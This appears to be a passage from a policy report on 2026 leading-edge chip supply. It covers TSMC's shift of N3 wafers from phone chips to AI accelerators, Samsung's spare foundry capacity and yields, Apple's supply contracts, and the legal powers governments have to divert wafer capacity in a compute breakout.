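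Nobody outside TSMC can say how many wafers it took from phone makers against their wishes. Wei told investors in April that the company did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Chiam and colleagues disagree, saying that AI customers were getting clear priority over consumer electronics. CNAS says TSMC reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, and reportedly turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit had just gained more N3 capacity.

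These accounts are consistent with TSMC offering consumer companies little or no growth and giving new capacity and freed slots to AI customers. None describes TSMC cancelling N3 wafers that a phone maker had already booked. But in July, Liu (2026) wrote in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* that phone-chip companies were moving their flagships to N2 mainly to avoid N3, the most heavily booked node. Some of the apparently voluntary moves were therefore a response to the shortage.

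### Converting N5 lines to N3

None of TSMC's new N3 fabs was due to start volume production before 2027, so the growth in 2026 had to come from existing buildings, through extra machines, higher productivity and converted N5 lines. TSMC said in April that it was converting 5-nanometre tools to N3 in Tainan, and it was still doing so in October.

TSMC can convert 4-nanometre lines to N3 because the two processes have a lot in common. Both use FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a thin upright fin of silicon, whereas N2 uses stacked sheets. Saleem, in *TSMC Reportedly Converting Its 4nm Node Capacity Into 3nm Chip Production Lines*, relays a Taiwanese report that 80–90% of the 4-nanometre equipment can also serve N3, and that a conversion takes 6–12 months.

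TSMC has not listed the reusable machines, but they probably include most of the lithography, cleaning, polishing and measuring equipment, and many of the etching and deposition machines. N3 has smaller features and more EUV layers, so a converted line needs additional EUV capacity and some new etching and deposition equipment. Engineers then have to install new settings on every machine, run test wafers, raise the yield and qualify the line. If the 6–12-month conversion period ends when the first production wafers enter the line, finished wafers will follow about 16 weeks later, or 10–16 months after the conversion began.

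A converted line also makes fewer wafers than before. A common industry estimate is about 14 EUV layers for N5 and about 19 for N3E. If EUV machines limit both lines and TSMC adds none, the number of wafers falls to

14 ÷ 19 ≈ 74%

of the old figure. The loss is smaller if TSMC brings in extra EUV machines, but then part of the output comes from expansion instead of conversion.

This ratio and N5 sales give a rough limit on how much conversion added to N3 capacity in 2026. N3 capacity was due to grow by about 55,000 wafers a month during the year. Getting all of that from conversion would have removed about 75,000 N5-family wafers a month, nearly 40% of the 192,000 a month implied by Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025. Yet N5-family revenue rose by about 1% between the first and third quarters. If prices rose by 10% over that time, N5-family output would have fallen by about 15,000 wafers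 a month, enough for about 11,000 on N3. Conversion was probably a useful but minor source of N3 wafers in 2026.

The loss on the older node matters because the N5 family makes accelerators as well as cheaper phone chips. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026 despite the move to N3. TSMC would lose least by converting machines that phone-chip companies no longer needed. Saleem reports that MediaTek and Qualcomm cut their 4-nanometre orders by 20,000–30,000 wafers, or 15–20 million phone chips. The article gives no period for the cut, so a monthly rate can't be calculated.

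It is also unclear how idle the 4-nanometre lines were. Saleem describes them as increasingly idle, but DIGITIMES's *台積电5月營收再飆高 NVIDIA等AI晶片放量、消弭客戶轉單消息* (2026) reported in June that the 3- and 4-nanometre processes were both full. Both accounts could be right if the cuts came later, or if other customers took the slots.

A government that needs accelerators quickly would usually be wrong to convert an N5 line to N3. Suppose it controlled an N5 line that started 10,000 phone wafers a month. If it switched the line to Blackwell, the first accelerator wafers would come out after about three months, and the line would finish about 90,000 by the end of the first year. If it instead converted the line to N3 in six months, the quickest case, the first wafers would come out in about the tenth month, and the line would finish fewer than 20,000 by the end of the year. To make up for that in the first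 year, each N3 wafer would have to be worth about five times as much as an N5 wafer. Even in the long run, it would have to be worth about 35% more, because the converted line would have lower output.

Conversion makes more sense for a party that has no finished accelerator design for its N5 lines or expects a contest of several years. The second condition applies to TSMC, because it plans for customers whose future accelerators will all need newer nodes.

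### Sending layers to other fabs

A quicker way for TSMC to raise the output of its N3 lines is to do part of the work elsewhere. Chiam and colleagues report that it was moving some N3 process layers to other fabs. TSMC itself mentions only "flexible capacity support" among N7, N5 and N3.

The practice works because only the transistors and the lowest wiring need the finest patterns, so older machines can make many of the thicker wires higher up. A wafer could go through the hardest steps on an N3 line, then travel in a sealed container to an N7 or N5 fab for some of the easier ones. TSMC hasn't disclosed which layers it moves or how many wafers are involved.

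The gain depends on which machines limit the line's output. Suppose the EUV machines on an N3 line could handle 175,000 wafers a month, but the machines for the upper wiring could handle only 160,000. If TSMC sent about 9% of the upper-wiring work to another fab, the whole line could run at 175,000. Sending more would not raise output further, because the EUV machines would then be the limit.

Moving layers needs no new building and little new equipment, so it can probably begin much sooner than a conversion. Engineers still have to match the second fab's machines to those in the first, so that each new layer lines up with the ones beneath it, and check that the finished chips are reliable. Transport adds cycle time and contamination risk. The older fab must also have spare machines. N7 is a likely source of these, since its share of TSMC's wafer revenue fell from 14% to 10% in a year, although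 its revenue in dollars barely changed.

The practice would complicate inspections under a production cap. An inspector who estimated a country's N3 capacity from the machines in its N3 fabs could get too low a figure, because machines in older fabs can add to that capacity. Counting blank wafers as they enter the N3 line would avoid this problem.

### How phone and PC chip companies responded

Phone-chip companies mostly responded in 2026 by moving some flagship processors to N2 and leaving others on N3. TechNews' *AI 晶片應用擴大，台積電 3 奈米版圖再延伸* (2026) reported in July that Samsung's new folding phones would use a version of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, an N3 chip. Using both nodes spreads the risk of a shortage but requires a second design.

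Moving to N2 may not help consumer chipmakers for long. CNAS reports that customers have already booked its capacity through 2028. TSMC said in October that N2's annual capacity would more than double in 2027, but AI companies want those wafers too.

Consumer products that companies delayed because they lacked N3 wafers are harder to find. Chiam and colleagues predicted that some firms would have to keep existing products on sale for longer. According to CNAS, Apple has said that the supply of TSMC chips limited its sales, which is good evidence of unmet demand but doesn't show how many wafers were missing. Apple is better protected than most phone makers, partly because of its purchase commitments.

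Phone prices rose, but more because of memory than wafers. Saleem reports that the working memory used in phones had tripled in price since early 2025, to about $10 a gigabyte. Working memory and storage now make up 54% of component costs in a cheap phone. Even if a phone-chip maker passed on all of a 15% rise in N3 wafer prices, the effect on the price of a phone would be small by comparison.

The memory shortage also made phone makers compete less with AI companies for logic wafers. A phone maker that can't afford enough memory needs fewer processors, and so fewer wafers. If memory had been cheap in 2026, phone companies would probably have competed harder for N3, and AI companies would have had to pay more or wait longer.

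Some customers looked to TSMC's rivals. Chiam and colleagues point to Tesla, which is using both TSMC and Samsung to make its AI5 and AI6 chips, and to Samsung's entry into Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. In April an analyst asked Wei whether tight capacity was driving customers away from TSMC. Wei replied that TSMC was building new fabs to meet their demand and that there was "no shortcut". Most of the known moves are by companies with AI chips. Phone makers had more reason to stay because they could use TSMC's newest node.

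The shortage has strengthened TSMC's position with all its customers. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly on the October call. TSMC can use that power to charge more and choose whom to supply first, but it has little reason to abandon phone makers, because it would need them again if AI demand collapsed. Wei has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether that demand is real.

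### Years of preparation behind a one-year shift

The share of N3 going to AI products changed over several quarters, but the companies involved had prepared for much longer. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a technology and its products, build the capacity and reach high volume, and that it therefore knows its customers' plans years ahead. Nvidia, Google and Amazon had begun designing their N3 chips long before wafer production started, and phone-chip companies had begun their N2 designs before N3 ran short. The speed of the shift in 2026 depended heavily on product schedules, as well as on prices and negotiations.

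With existing accelerator designs, the N3 lines could have switched completely to accelerators in about 16 weeks. The market-driven shift was slower, with AI products going from a minority of N3 output to a little under 60% over about a year, if the SemiAnalysis model is right. The case therefore doesn't show how quickly an ordered switch could happen. But it shows that N3 lines can make phone chips and accelerators side by side in very large numbers, which is stronger evidence than the small batches of car chips in 2021.

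In other ways, diverting wafers was easier in 2026 than it would be in a breakout. Many phone makers could move to N2, whereas in a breakout a government would probably divert N2 as well. TSMC also had time to plan its packaging capacity to match its wafer output. Chiam and colleagues note that it had no reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its N3 output could fill. Their estimates of how many accelerators could be made from the phone wafers assume enough memory and packaging.

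The shift has also reduced how much a later diversion on N3 could add to AI output. With AI products at 60% of the node's output, diverting all the remaining wafers would raise AI output on N3 by two-thirds. At the 86% share forecast for 2027, the increase would be only 16%. By then, more of the consumer wafers would be on N2, for which fewer accelerator designs are finished.

A strict production cap would probably reverse the trend. TSMC would have to sell the capacity freed from accelerators, and the obvious buyers would be companies that design phone and PC chips, perhaps at lower prices. N3 would again be mainly a consumer node, as it was in 2025, but with several proven accelerator designs ready to go back into production on it.

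## Samsung's foundry: spare capacity and the cost of moving a design

When TSMC ran short of capacity in 2026, some of its customers looked to Samsung, the world's second-largest foundry. Samsung had been short of orders for years, and in late 2024 about half of its foundry capacity was idle. Whoever controlled those lines could have made more chips without taking wafers from phone makers. By late 2026 most of the spare capacity was gone, and few accelerators had been designed to use what remained.

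### Capacity and utilisation

Samsung doesn't publish its capacity for each node. SemiWiki's *163% Production Surge and Major Clients Help Samsung Challenge TSMC* cites a year-old forecast by Counterpoint Research that Samsung's 2-nanometre capacity would reach 21,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, less than a quarter of the estimate for TSMC's N2. Most of this capacity must be in South Korea, because Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, is only starting up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, Samsung planned trial production at Taylor by the end of 2026 and mass production in 2027, with a goal of about 50,000 wafer starts a month.

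There is no public total for the 4-nanometre lines. But Shaik (2026), in *Samsung Foundry's 4nm production fully booked through next year*, reported in August that customers had booked them through 2027 and that Samsung was offering its 5-nanometre process instead.

Reports conflict on how full Samsung's other lines are. Shaik put the company's overall utilisation at 70–80%. But Samsung told investors in July that its lines at 8 nanometres and below had reached maximum utilisation, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The lower figure may include older nodes, although Samsung could hardly offer slots on its 5-nanometre lines if they were completely full.

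The 2-nanometre lines probably also have some spare capacity. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*, reports that in October Samsung forecast utilisation above 100% for 2027 at 8 nanometres and below. Samsung also expected utilisation of its advanced lines to improve greatly in the second half of 2027, when a big customer's 2-nanometre product enters mass production. Such an improvement would be unlikely if those lines were already full.

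### Yield on large dies

Samsung's 2-nanometre yield was near 55% in April, according to Tom's Hardware, which stresses that such figures are outside estimates. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* that by July the market assumed the yield had passed 60%.

Neither figure comes with a die size, but the node's main product at the time was a phone processor. If 55% is the yield for a die of one square centimetre, the textbook formula implies about 0.6 defects per square centimetre. A die of 4.3 square centimetres, half the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, would then have a yield of

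e^(−4.3 × 0.6) ≈ 8%

and a full-size accelerator die would have a yield below 1%. Spare circuits would improve on this, and some phone chips fail because they are too slow, a problem that doesn't grow with area in the same way. Even so, a process that is good enough for phone chips may be close to useless for large accelerators.

Samsung's 4-nanometre process is much more mature. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA甫宣布Groq 3 LPX量產 三星4奈米LPU良率傳突破80%* (2026) cites a report that the yield there on Groq 3, an Nvidia data-centre chip, had risen above 80%.

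### How much goes to phones

Samsung's own phone processor, the Exynos 2600, was the first commercial product on the company's 2-nanometre process. It goes into a quarter to a third of Galaxy S26 phones, reportedly because low yields limit the supply. If Samsung builds 35 million of these phones in a year and 30% use the Exynos, it would need roughly 31,000 wafers, or 2,600 a month, at about 340 working chips per wafer. Even at double that rate in busy months, the Exynos would use only a quarter of the forecast 2-nanometre capacity.

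Other customers use some of the remaining capacity. Counterpoint Research's *The Key Process of Samsung Foundry’s Future* (2025) lists cryptocurrency-mining chips and a Qualcomm phone processor among the early orders, though Tom's Hardware describes Samsung's talks with Qualcomm as unconfirmed. Samsung also planned to start mass production of a second-generation 2-nanometre mobile chip in the last quarter of 2026.

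Samsung's foundry depends less on phones than it used to. High-performance computing now brings in 28% of its revenue across all nodes, up from 5% in 2017, according to *삼성전자 "2029년 파운드리 고객사 4배·HPC 매출 비중 66%로 확대* (황, 2026). Samsung wants to raise that share to 66% by 2029.

### Tesla's AI5, one chip at two foundries

Tesla's AI5 is the best public example of what it takes to make the same chip at two foundries. Tesla designed it for robots and its own AI training clusters. TSMC will make it on N3E in Arizona, and Samsung on a 2-nanometre process in Taylor. Elon Musk has said the two versions will differ slightly but run the same software, according to TrendForce's *Musk Signals Tesla AI5 Mass Production Delay to 2027* (2025).

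The Samsung and TSMC versions of Tesla's chip have the same functions but different layouts. They also use different kinds of transistor, since TSMC's N3E has fins and Samsung's process has stacked sheets. Each version therefore needs its own mask set, and Tesla has to test engineering samples from each foundry before mass production. Jin (2026) reports in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC* that Tesla is working with a Taiwanese design partner, Global Unichip, on the TSMC version, which is about a quarter ahead of Samsung's.

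| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Tesla confirms that both foundries will make AI5 |
| Late March 2026 | Date code on a sample marked as Korean |
| April 2026 | Musk announces the tape-out |
| July 2026 | A Samsung engineer announces the tape-out of Samsung's version |
| April to mid-2027 | Planned start of volume production |

The last row combines two dates. In July, Musk spoke of mid-2027, according to 황 (2026) in *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*. In December, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* gave April 2027. The first chips may well come from TSMC, since its version is further along.

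Samsung's version will need nine to twelve months from tape-out to volume production if Tesla keeps to this plan. Counting from October 2025, the whole process will take at least 18 months. That falls within the 17–29 months estimated above for moving a design to another foundry, but the work started before then. Judging by its date code, the sample was packaged in the 13th week of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*. A 2-nanometre wafer normally takes about 17 weeks to make, so the sample's layout was probably finished by the winter. The tape-outs announced in April and July may have been for later revisions.

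The roughly three-month gap between the versions is a poor measure of how long a move takes. Tesla planned for both foundries well before either version was final, so the work on the two layouts could overlap. A company that turned to Samsung only after finishing a TSMC design would have to do the second layout from scratch.

In 2025 Musk said that Tesla's next chip, AI6, would use the same fabs as AI5, but Tesla seems to have dropped that plan. Mujtaba's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* reports a newer plan in which Samsung makes AI6 in Texas and TSMC makes an improved version, AI6.5, in Arizona. Samsung's contract for AI6 is worth $16.5 billion and runs to 2033. According to Tom's Hardware, AI6 has reportedly slipped by about six months because of a delayed engineering run on Samsung's 2-nanometre line.

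AI5 uses the same type of memory as phones rather than HBM, so stopping phone production would free some of the memory it needs. But TweakTown estimates that each AI5 may carry 192 gigabytes, so supplying one chip could take the memory of 16 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

### Nvidia's Groq 3

Samsung already makes one data-centre AI chip, Nvidia's Groq 3, in large numbers on its 4-nanometre process at Pyeongtaek. *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3* (Wang, 2026) puts production at about 10,000 wafers a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027. The chip came out of a December 2025 deal in which Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hire most of its key engineers, according to SamMobile (2026).

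Groq 3 is for inference, running a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객*, explains that it keeps data in fast memory on the die, which cuts delays but makes it less suitable for training. Each chip holds only 500 megabytes, so a rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need eight racks. Nvidia intends its GPUs to do the training and general computing alongside Groq 3 chips.

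Groq 3's two advantages for a breakout are that its design is proven on a line that also makes consumer chips and that it needs no HBM. Samsung could give it more 4-nanometre wafer starts and have finished wafers in three or four months. A party that already had a powerful model could use the chips to run many more copies of it, but a party that still had to train one would gain much less.

### Idle and occupied capacity

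Diverting 10,000 occupied wafer starts a month would reduce the world's supply of phone processors by about five million a month, at 500 working chips per wafer. Using the same number of idle starts would not reduce that supply. It would also give customers no reason to complain or enforce a contract, so other governments would lose one possible warning that a breakout had begun.

Idle lines can also deliver wafers sooner, perhaps in eight weeks, because the first wafers spend little time in queues. The foundry would still need enough staff and materials to run the extra machines.

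However, production lines usually stand idle for a reason. Samsung's 2-nanometre lines have had low yields and few customers, and a government order would not remove either problem. Idle lines are also expensive. Analysts put the combined losses of Samsung's foundry and chip-design units at 3.18 trillion won for 2024, which Samsung could bear only because its memory business was profitable.

A production cap on accelerators could create a more dangerous kind of idle capacity. The lines that had made them would be partly idle until phone and PC companies took over the slots, and the masks needed to make more accelerators would still be at hand.

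### How many wafers Samsung could switch

Revenue gives a rough estimate of how much leading-edge capacity Samsung uses for consumer chips. Its foundry earned about $3.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and expected advanced nodes to bring in more than half of its revenue in the second half of the year. If the 28% of revenue from high-performance computing all comes from those nodes, at least 22%, or about $235 million a month, comes from other advanced chips, mostly for phones. Assuming an average price of $10,000–15,000 per wafer, that is 16,000–23,000 wafers a month.

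The 2-nanometre and 5-nanometre lines may have idle capacity for roughly another 5,000 wafer starts a month. A central estimate is therefore that about 25,000 wafer starts a month would be available for AI accelerators if Samsung stopped making consumer logic chips and filled every line.

The true number could easily be as low as 10,000 or as high as 40,000. Wafer prices are confidential, and Samsung hasn't said which nodes count as advanced. Some of the wafers counted here as consumer chips may be for cars or HBM. The estimate excludes Taylor because it was not yet in mass production.

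TSMC's N5, N3 and N2 lines together have capacity for roughly 460,000 wafers a month, so Samsung's 25,000 would equal about 5% of that. Consumer and other non-AI chips on N3 alone probably used about 64,000 wafers a month in 2026.

### Memory and packaging under one roof

Samsung is the only one of the three HBM makers that also runs a leading-edge foundry, and it offers advanced packaging, so in principle it could make a whole accelerator without waiting for another supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung has agreed to do this for Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, combining 2-nanometre dies with advanced packaging.

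This would save little time in the first months. Samsung makes HBM on separate lines, so it can't use phone-processor wafers for memory, and accelerators made at TSMC already use much of its HBM. Advanced packaging has to pass qualification with each new chip. Industry observers cited by TrendForce say Samsung still has to show it can package Broadcom's chips in volume.

The two businesses also compete for wafers. Samsung makes the base dies for its HBM4 on its 4-nanometre process. If Samsung gave every 4-nanometre wafer to Groq 3, it would have no base dies for new HBM4, and Nvidia would lose the supplier of roughly a quarter of the HBM4 for its Rubin GPUs. A government would do better to divert only the wafers used for phone chips.

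### A reserve for the second year

There is a reasonable case for counting Samsung as a useful reserve, since it has a proven AI chip in volume production, some idle machines and a growing number of interested customers. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering it as a manufacturer (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). Each order that goes ahead would add a finished accelerator design to Samsung's lines. A party cut off from Taiwan might also have no better foundry available.

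Samsung looks too small to change the outcome much in the first year of a breakout begun in late 2026. Only the 4-nanometre part of its 25,000 wafers could switch immediately, and only to an inference chip. The idle 5-nanometre slots would need a reworked layout. The 2-nanometre wafers would have to wait for AI5, and at an 8% yield, each wafer would produce about 11 working chips out of 140.

The Taylor fab could change this from 2027 onwards. At its planned size, it would start twice as many wafers a month as Samsung could divert today. It is in the United States, and Tesla's chips would give it designs that are ready to make. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that Samsung's foundry comeback depends on yields and stable output at Taylor. The fab's value in a breakout depends on them too, because 50,000 wafer starts at an 8% yield would produce fewer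 working AI5 chips than 10,000 starts at a 50% yield.

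## Apple's commitments to TSMC: contracts and who can override them

Samsung had idle lines that a government could fill without displacing any customers, but TSMC's N3 and N2 lines are full. Diverting their wafers means taking slots that customers have already booked. Apple has been the main customer for TSMC's new nodes for over a decade, and its dealings with TSMC show what commits a wafer slot to a customer and who could override that commitment.

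### How Apple secured its place on new nodes

Samsung made the first iPhone processors while also selling rival phones, so Apple looked for another manufacturer. Intel turned it down. According to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Apple executive Jeff Williams then asked TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, to build 20-nanometre capacity on an unprecedented scale. Williams suggested that TSMC cut its dividend to pay for it, but TSMC borrowed instead and committed $10 billion in 2013. Chang later said that he had "bet the company" but didn't think he would lose.

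Apple's main contribution was a promise to fill TSMC's new fabs, but Apple could still use other suppliers. In 2015 Samsung won more than 60% of the orders for Apple's next processor, and TSMC became the sole manufacturer only after Apple left Samsung in 2016.

Since the 20-nanometre node, Apple has taken more than half of each new TSMC node's output at launch, and sometimes nearly all of it. A new node starts with poor yields, which improve as engineers study the faults on thousands of wafers. Kundojjala and colleagues argue that Apple in effect paid for this learning by buying early and in bulk. TSMC also knew Apple's orders about three years ahead, so it could build fabs with little fear of leaving them empty.

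By 2020 neither Apple nor TSMC could easily leave the other. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that moving Apple's chips to another foundry would cost $2–5 billion for redesign and requalification and leave Apple with inferior products for two or three years. In 2025 Apple used about 130,000 wafers a month across all nodes and spent about $24 billion at TSMC, a fifth of the foundry's revenue.

### What the purchase obligations cover

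The growth in Apple's manufacturing purchase obligations is a poor measure of what Apple owes TSMC. These obligations, purchases Apple has committed to but not yet paid for, grew from $8.7 billion in 2010 to $71 billion in 2022, and Kundojjala and colleagues cite this growth as a measure of Apple's weight in the supply chain. But Samsung was still making the iPhone's processor in 2010, and Apple paid TSMC almost nothing as late as 2013.

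Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, reports that the obligations cover the companies that assemble its products and a wide variety of component suppliers, but it doesn't name TSMC. The total was $57.0 billion on 27 June 2026, with all but $0.8 billion due within 12 months. According to Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026), the total rose by another $33 billion over the following quarter, mainly because of memory prices.

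TSMC's share of the June total can only be estimated. According to Apple's annual reports from the early 2010s, its commitments typically covered up to 150 days of forecast needs. If that still holds for wafers, and Apple spends $24 billion a year at TSMC, its firm orders there are worth about $10 billion. If the orders cover a full year, they are worth $24 billion. TSMC's share would therefore be between 17% and 42%.

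Apple separately reports unconditional purchase obligations with more than a year to run. These came to $27.6 billion in June 2026, up from the $11.2 billion listed for September 2024 in Apple's earlier note on *Commitments, Contingencies and Supply Concentrations*. Multi-year deals for chip capacity may explain some of the increase, but the category also includes licensed content and distribution rights. Only $7.7 billion falls due in fiscal 2027. Even if Apple owed all of that to TSMC, it would cover less than a third of Apple's annual spending there.

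These figures also cover only what Apple must pay its suppliers. A wafer slot depends on what TSMC must deliver to Apple, which neither company publishes.

### Forecasts, deposits and take-or-pay

The contract between Apple and TSMC is secret, but other companies' filings show how such deals generally work. A customer first gives the foundry a forecast of the wafers it will need. Forecasts are usually not binding, though the foundry plans its capacity around them. Closer to production, a purchase order fixes the quantity, price and delivery date. A customer that cancels after production has started normally pays for the work already done.

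When capacity is scarce, customers may have to pay in advance. Nvidia disclosed in late 2021 that it had prepaid $1.64 billion under long-term supply agreements and would owe another $1.79 billion. TSMC's accounts have also listed deposits that unnamed customers made to guarantee capacity. The guarantee can be a firm right to a set number of wafer starts or only a promise of reasonable efforts, which protects the customer much less in a shortage.

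A take-or-pay clause makes the customer pay for reserved wafers even if it doesn't take them. Under a strict clause, a company that reserved 10,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each but ordered only 7,000 would still owe $60 million for the other 3,000. AMD had this kind of agreement with GlobalFoundries, the foundry it had spun off. In December 2012, AMD agreed to pay $320 million to get out of part of that commitment for one quarter.

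Take-or-pay clauses and deposits mostly protect the foundry. Customers tend to get weaker protection, because supply contracts often limit the seller's liability to a refund or replacement and exclude the buyer's lost profits. If Apple's contract has these limits, TSMC might owe little more than the price of the wafers it failed to deliver. Apple may well have negotiated better terms, such as fixed penalties for delay. It could also ask a court to order delivery, arguing that no other foundry can make its chips, but the order would have to be enforceable in Taiwan.

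Apple's future orders are probably its best protection. If TSMC broke a promise to Apple, it would risk losing $24 billion of business a year and the customer most likely to fill its next node. Every other customer would also have a reason to doubt TSMC's guarantees.

### Apple's priority in 2026

Growth in accelerator orders has made Apple less important to TSMC. *The Reordering To AI/HPC* (Bajarin, January 2026) forecast that Nvidia would overtake Apple as TSMC's largest customer that year, spending about $33 billion against Apple's $27 billion. Kundojjala and colleagues expected Apple's share of N2 to fall to 48%, the first time in a decade that Apple would not dominate a new node. They expected its share to recover to 67% on A14, a later node that TSMC is designing for both phones and data centres.

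Bajarin estimates that Apple will take 37% of N3 wafers in 2026, while SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI products will take just under 60%. Together, these shares would leave only a few per cent for Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel's PC chips, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong.

Apple's own statements are better evidence of how it fared. In April, Tim Cook, then its chief executive, said the availability of advanced nodes was the main constraint on iPhone supply. MacRumors' *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) linked this to demand for AI chips made on the same 3-nanometre process. In July, according to Snell's transcript *One last time, this is Tim* (2026), Cook again named advanced nodes as the main constraint. But he called the root cause "a demand forecast issue" and denied that any supplier was at fault. iPhone revenue had grown 22% in a year and Mac revenue 29%, more than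 Apple had planned for. Apple had been bringing deliveries forward, and the supply chain had less flexibility than usual.

These explanations are compatible. Apple seems to have received the wafers it had forecast, but it couldn't get many more at short notice because accelerator companies had taken the spare capacity. If so, a favoured customer has priority for its planned volume but little claim to extra wafers. Cook did not say that TSMC had cancelled any of Apple's orders.

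Apple has an incentive to blame its shortages on strong sales. *Apple's results mask uncertain demand as supply constraints ease* (Liu, November 2026) cites supply-chain sources who found the company less confident about sales volumes in private than in its presentation to investors. By then the shortage was easing because Apple's newest processors had moved to N2. Six Colors reports that Apple still expected Mac and iPad supply to be tight through the holiday quarter.

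### The price of a buy-out

An accelerator company could try to pay phone companies to give up their slots. The SemiAnalysis model has 437,000 N3 wafers going to phones in 2026. At $20,000 a wafer, they would cost

437,000 × $20,000 ≈ $8.7 billion

At the $17,000–22,000 per wafer that Epoch AI uses, the total is $7.4–9.6 billion. That covers only manufacturing, and phone companies would also want compensation for the phones they could no longer sell.

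Those phones are worth far more than the wafers. Apple's iPhone sales alone came to about $254 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, which is 29 times the cost of the wafers. That total combines the $196.5 billion in Apple's filing for the first three quarters with the $57.6 billion that MacDailyNews (2026) gives for the last. The comparison is rough, because some iPhones use chips from other nodes and some N3 wafers go to other brands.

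A second estimate starts from the number of wafers. If each wafer yields 500 working processors, 437,000 wafers would supply nearly 220 million phones. The table is based on an assumed average price of $800 per phone and an assumed gross margin of 40%, roughly Apple's margin on its products in the first nine months of the fiscal year.

| | Per wafer | All 437,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the wafers | $20,000 | $8.7 billion |
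| Phone makers' lost gross profit | $160,000 | $70 billion |
| Sales value of the phones | $400,000 | $175 billion |

Full compensation for lost profit would therefore cost about eight times as much as the wafers. The estimate is too high for phone makers with thinner margins than Apple's, but it leaves out the screens, batteries and assembly work that phone makers would already have committed to buy. It also leaves out later losses, such as lower income from Apple's services, which earned about $123 billion in the same fiscal year and depend on people continuing to buy its devices.

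Accelerator companies could probably still afford such a buy-out. If a wafer yields 25 accelerators with two large dies each, the $160,000 adds $6,400 to the cost of each, and leading accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Yet none on this scale is publicly known. One reason may be that a customer can't normally sell its slot without the foundry's consent, and TSMC wants to keep both its consumer-chip and its accelerator customers. Apple would also be reluctant to give up a year of iPhones at almost any price. And until memory and packaging supply catches up, more logic wafers are worth less to the buyer than this calculation implies.

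### What Washington can order

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies in the United States to put orders for national defence ahead of all others. A company that normally supplies the product must generally accept such a "rated" order and pass the priority on to its own suppliers. The Act also protects the company from damages if obeying the order makes it break another contract. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically.

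The Defense Department issues roughly 300,000 rated orders a year under the Defense Production Act, and most cause little disruption. In 2020 the government used the Act to speed up the supply of ventilators and vaccines. There is no known case of the government using it to take leading-edge wafer starts from a phone company. During the 2021 chip shortage, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the possibility of using the Act to obtain supply data from chip companies, but TSMC and others responded to a voluntary request.

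A Vietnam War-era lawsuit shows how a displaced customer might fare in court. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over airliners that arrived late because military production took priority. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In 1976 an appeals court overturned the verdict, holding that the contract's clause on excusable delays covered delays caused by informal government requests as well as formal orders.

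The Act's weakness in a breakout is that a rated order would bind TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, Samsung's fabs in Texas and Intel's American fabs, but not a fab in Taiwan. In January 2026 Kundojjala and colleagues put Arizona's share of leading-edge production below 5%. Five per cent of TSMC's capacity on its N5, N3 and N2 lines would be about 23,000 wafers a month, and most of the memory and packaging would still have to come from Asia.

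Washington might also try to order Apple, as an American company, to release its slots in Taiwan, but TSMC would still have to agree to fill them with accelerators. Washington has shown only that it can stop TSMC's Taiwanese lines from supplying particular customers, as it did with Huawei. A similar rule against phone processors would empty the slots without determining which chips filled them, though TSMC would have good commercial reasons to choose accelerators.

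### What Taiwan and South Korea can order

Taiwan's government could directly give orders to most of TSMC's fabs. The constitution allows the president, with the cabinet's approval, to issue an emergency decree to address an imminent threat to national security or a serious economic crisis. The legislature must confirm the decree within ten days. President Lee Teng-hui used this power after the 1999 earthquake. A separate mobilisation law requires the government to plan in peacetime how it would use private industry in a war.

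In early 2020, Taiwan requisitioned the entire output of its face-mask factories under its infectious-disease law. This precedent is closer to a diversion of wafer capacity because the state decided who received private companies' products. But the factories kept making masks, whereas a fab would have to switch to a different product designed by another company.

A 1987 agreement also lets Taiwan's government, or a user it designates, take up to 35% of the capacity of TSMC, which began as a project of a state research institute. TSMC has long disclosed the agreement in its financial statements and has reported there that the government had not used this right. The agreement applies only if TSMC's existing commitments to customers do not suffer, so it would free few wafers in a full fab. Informal pressure might achieve more, as it did for carmakers in 2021.

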